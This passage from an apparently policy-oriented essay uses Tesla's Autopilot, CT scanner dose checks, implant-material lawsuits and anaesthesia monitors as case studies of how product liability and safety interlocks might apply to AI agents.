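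A suitable interlock for driver-assistance systems already existed. In 2017 General Motors launched Super Cruise, which worked only on motorways the company had mapped, and which used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. The same year, after a fatal crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board advised Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but in 2020 the board's chairman complained that Tesla still had not.

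NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened an investigation in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from motorways, but it didn't generally prevent them from using it there.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes before closing its investigation in April 2024, and found at least 13 fatal ones to which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have contributed. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it and drivers could easily reverse part of it.

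A later trial concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot along a road that ended at a junction. He reached for a dropped phone with one foot on the accelerator, and the car went through the junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on that kind of road.

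In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had won earlier jury trials over Autopilot in California. After the Miami verdict, Tesla said it would appeal. It also asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but the judge refused in February 2026.

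The verdict came after the 2023 recall, so it can't have caused it, though the prospect of lawsuits may have contributed. The verdict's effect on later designs is hard to isolate. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in North America and promoted its more capable paid system instead, but it had other reasons to do so. A California judge had recently found the name Autopilot misleading, and Tesla wanted more customers to pay for the other system.

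Of the six products, Autopilot is the most like an AI agent, because its manufacturer can change it after sale. Tesla did not follow the NTSB's advice for six years, but once it agreed to act, it could send the repair to two million cars without bringing them into a workshop. Easy updates make it cheaper to correct a design, but don't give a company a reason to do so. They also give regulators more to check, since a manufacturer can weaken a limit as easily as it can add one.

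The trial also showed the value of a product's records. Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert hired by the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's computer. Someone harmed by an AI agent that runs on the developer's servers would have no such computer to examine.

### CT scanners, medical implants and research on innovation

The cases so far concern devices that engineers had already invented or knew how to build. Liability might also affect which devices they invent. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, economists at the University of Toronto and Harvard Business School, have studied two episodes in medicine and found opposite results.

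The first case involved CT scanners, which use X-rays to image the inside of the body. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a hospital in Los Angeles had given 206 patients about eight times the expected dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings and didn't notice the error for 18 months, even though some patients lost patches of hair. The FDA later counted about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It found that the scanners had not malfunctioned, but asked the manufacturers to add safeguards.

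In "Risk-Mitigating Technologies" (2021), Galasso and Luo compared radiation devices with other medical devices before and after news broke that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. Patents on ways to reduce radiation risk increased, and manufacturers released more new products. Galasso and Luo attribute this mainly to a change in how hospitals and patients saw the danger. Patients also sued and regulators intervened at about the same time, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

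Scanner manufacturers agreed on a standard for dose checks in 2010. Scanners that meet the standard warn the operator before a scan if the planned dose is above a set level, and make the operator confirm the scan if the dose is above a second, higher level. Under a 2014 law, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, cut its payments to hospitals for scans on machines without these checks by 5% in 2016 and by 15% from 2017.

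This episode is fairly relevant to agents because manufacturers could add the checks to many existing scanners through software upgrades. It also shows that a large customer can encourage a safeguard without a mandate or a lawsuit, much as the Stop Rogue AI Act would try to do through federal contracts. But a dose check relies on someone reading the warning, and an agent makes far more requests in a day than a scanner does.

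The second episode began with jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company in Texas. The implants contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of them broke apart and damaged patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent far more on them than it had earned from selling Vitek the Teflon. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

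Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices in "When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?" (2022). After the lawsuits, implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own research on plastics didn't fall noticeably, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

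Patents don't measure how many people benefit from what companies invent, and some of the lost implants might have been dangerous. Still, the episode shows how a bankrupt manufacturer can pass a liability problem to its suppliers. When a start-up's agent causes harm and the start-up can't pay, victims will seek compensation from the developer of the underlying model. If that developer earns little from start-ups, it may decide to sell only to large customers. But unlike DuPont, which couldn't change the Teflon in a patient's jaw, a model developer can retrain its model, monitor its use and withdraw access, so making it liable could improve the design.

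In "Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation" (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. When those costs were low or moderate, higher liability went with more research and more new products. When they were very high, higher liability went with less of both. They estimated that the average level of liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The increase was mostly in research on products rather than manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims of defective design.

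The study's data came from the early 1980s and included few companies like today's software developers. It also measured research in general, and a company can spend more on research without making anything safer. The results suggest that neither side should expect more liability always to push innovation in one direction, but a legislature can't use them to find where the turning point would be for AI agents.

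### Anaesthesia

Patients under a general anaesthetic can suffer brain damage within minutes if they stop getting oxygen. In the early 1980s an anaesthetist might notice the problem only when the patient's skin turned blue or the heart slowed. Two monitors give earlier warning. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to measure the oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide that the patient breathes out.

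Malpractice claims gave the profession a reason to adopt these monitors. Anaesthetists accounted for a much larger share of payouts than of insured doctors, and their premiums rose sharply. Harvard's teaching hospitals, which shared an insurer, studied their past accidents and adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists followed with national standards in 1986 and required pulse oximetry from 1990. Some insurers offered lower premiums to anaesthetists who used the monitors.

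The society also persuaded insurers to open their files on settled claims. John Tinker and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 of these claims in 1989 and judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. In almost all these cases, a pulse oximeter and a capnograph together would have been enough. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, so they may have overestimated what a monitor would have shown at the time.

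Monitors only warn people, but anaesthetic machines also have interlocks. Pins on small gas cylinders fit only the matching socket, which makes it hard to connect nitrous oxide in place of oxygen. A linkage between the gas controls stops an anaesthetist from reducing oxygen below about a quarter of the mixture. Manufacturers and doctors required these interlocks through technical standards, and hospitals replaced machines that lacked them. In 1997, Robert Caplan and colleagues examined 3,791 claims and found that only 72 involved gas delivery equipment. Misuse was about three times as common as equipment failure in those 72 claims.

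The interlocks do not check which gas is flowing. If somebody fills the hospital's oxygen pipe with the wrong gas, the linkage will still make that gas a quarter of the mixture, so machines also need a separate oxygen sensor. A payment cap has a similar weakness because it checks only the amount.

Anaesthesia became much safer, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from these devices. At the Harvard hospitals, healthy patients suffered ten serious accidents in about 757,000 operations before the standards and one accident in about 244,000 operations afterwards. The old rate would have led to about three accidents in the later period, so chance could explain the difference. In a trial published in 1993, Jakob Møller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have pulse oximetry or not. The monitors detected many more cases of low oxygen, but the trial found no significant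 reduction in deaths or overall complications. Drugs and training also improved over the period.

The example is still encouraging for supporters of liability, because the threat of claims led to specific safeguards before any national law required them. But anaesthetists had advantages that agent developers lack. They belonged to one profession, their insurers held years of comparable claims, and the patient was usually in the same room when something went wrong. A hospital could also keep the same monitor for years, while an agent's developer may replace the model every few months. Insurers and developers could pool incident reports to learn faster, but they would need to record which version of the agent was running in each case.

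### How long each device took

The table counts from the first major outside pressure for each device, or from its commercial launch where stated.

| Product and device | Which pressure came first | How long adoption took | Whether it stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table saws: blade brake | The inventor's licensing offers in 2000, then a petition to the regulator in 2003 | On sale from 2004, but still missing from most cheap saws | Yes on SawStop's saws; Bosch's version left the US market |
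| Trains: automatic control | Safety-board advice in 1970 | 38 years to a mandate and 12 more to finish | Yes, though railways had removed many earlier systems |
| Cars: seat-belt interlock | A federal safety standard | Almost immediate, for 1974 models | No; Congress banned the requirement after about 14 months |
| Tesla's Autopilot: limits on where it works | Safety-board advice in 2017 | Six years to a partial remedy | Partly; drivers could reverse some of the changes |
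| CT scanners: dose checks | Publicity and an FDA warning in 2009 | One year to an industry standard, and about seven to the first payment cuts | Yes |
| Anaesthesia: oxygen monitors | Malpractice claims and insurance costs | About seven years from commercial launch to a national professional requirement | Yes |
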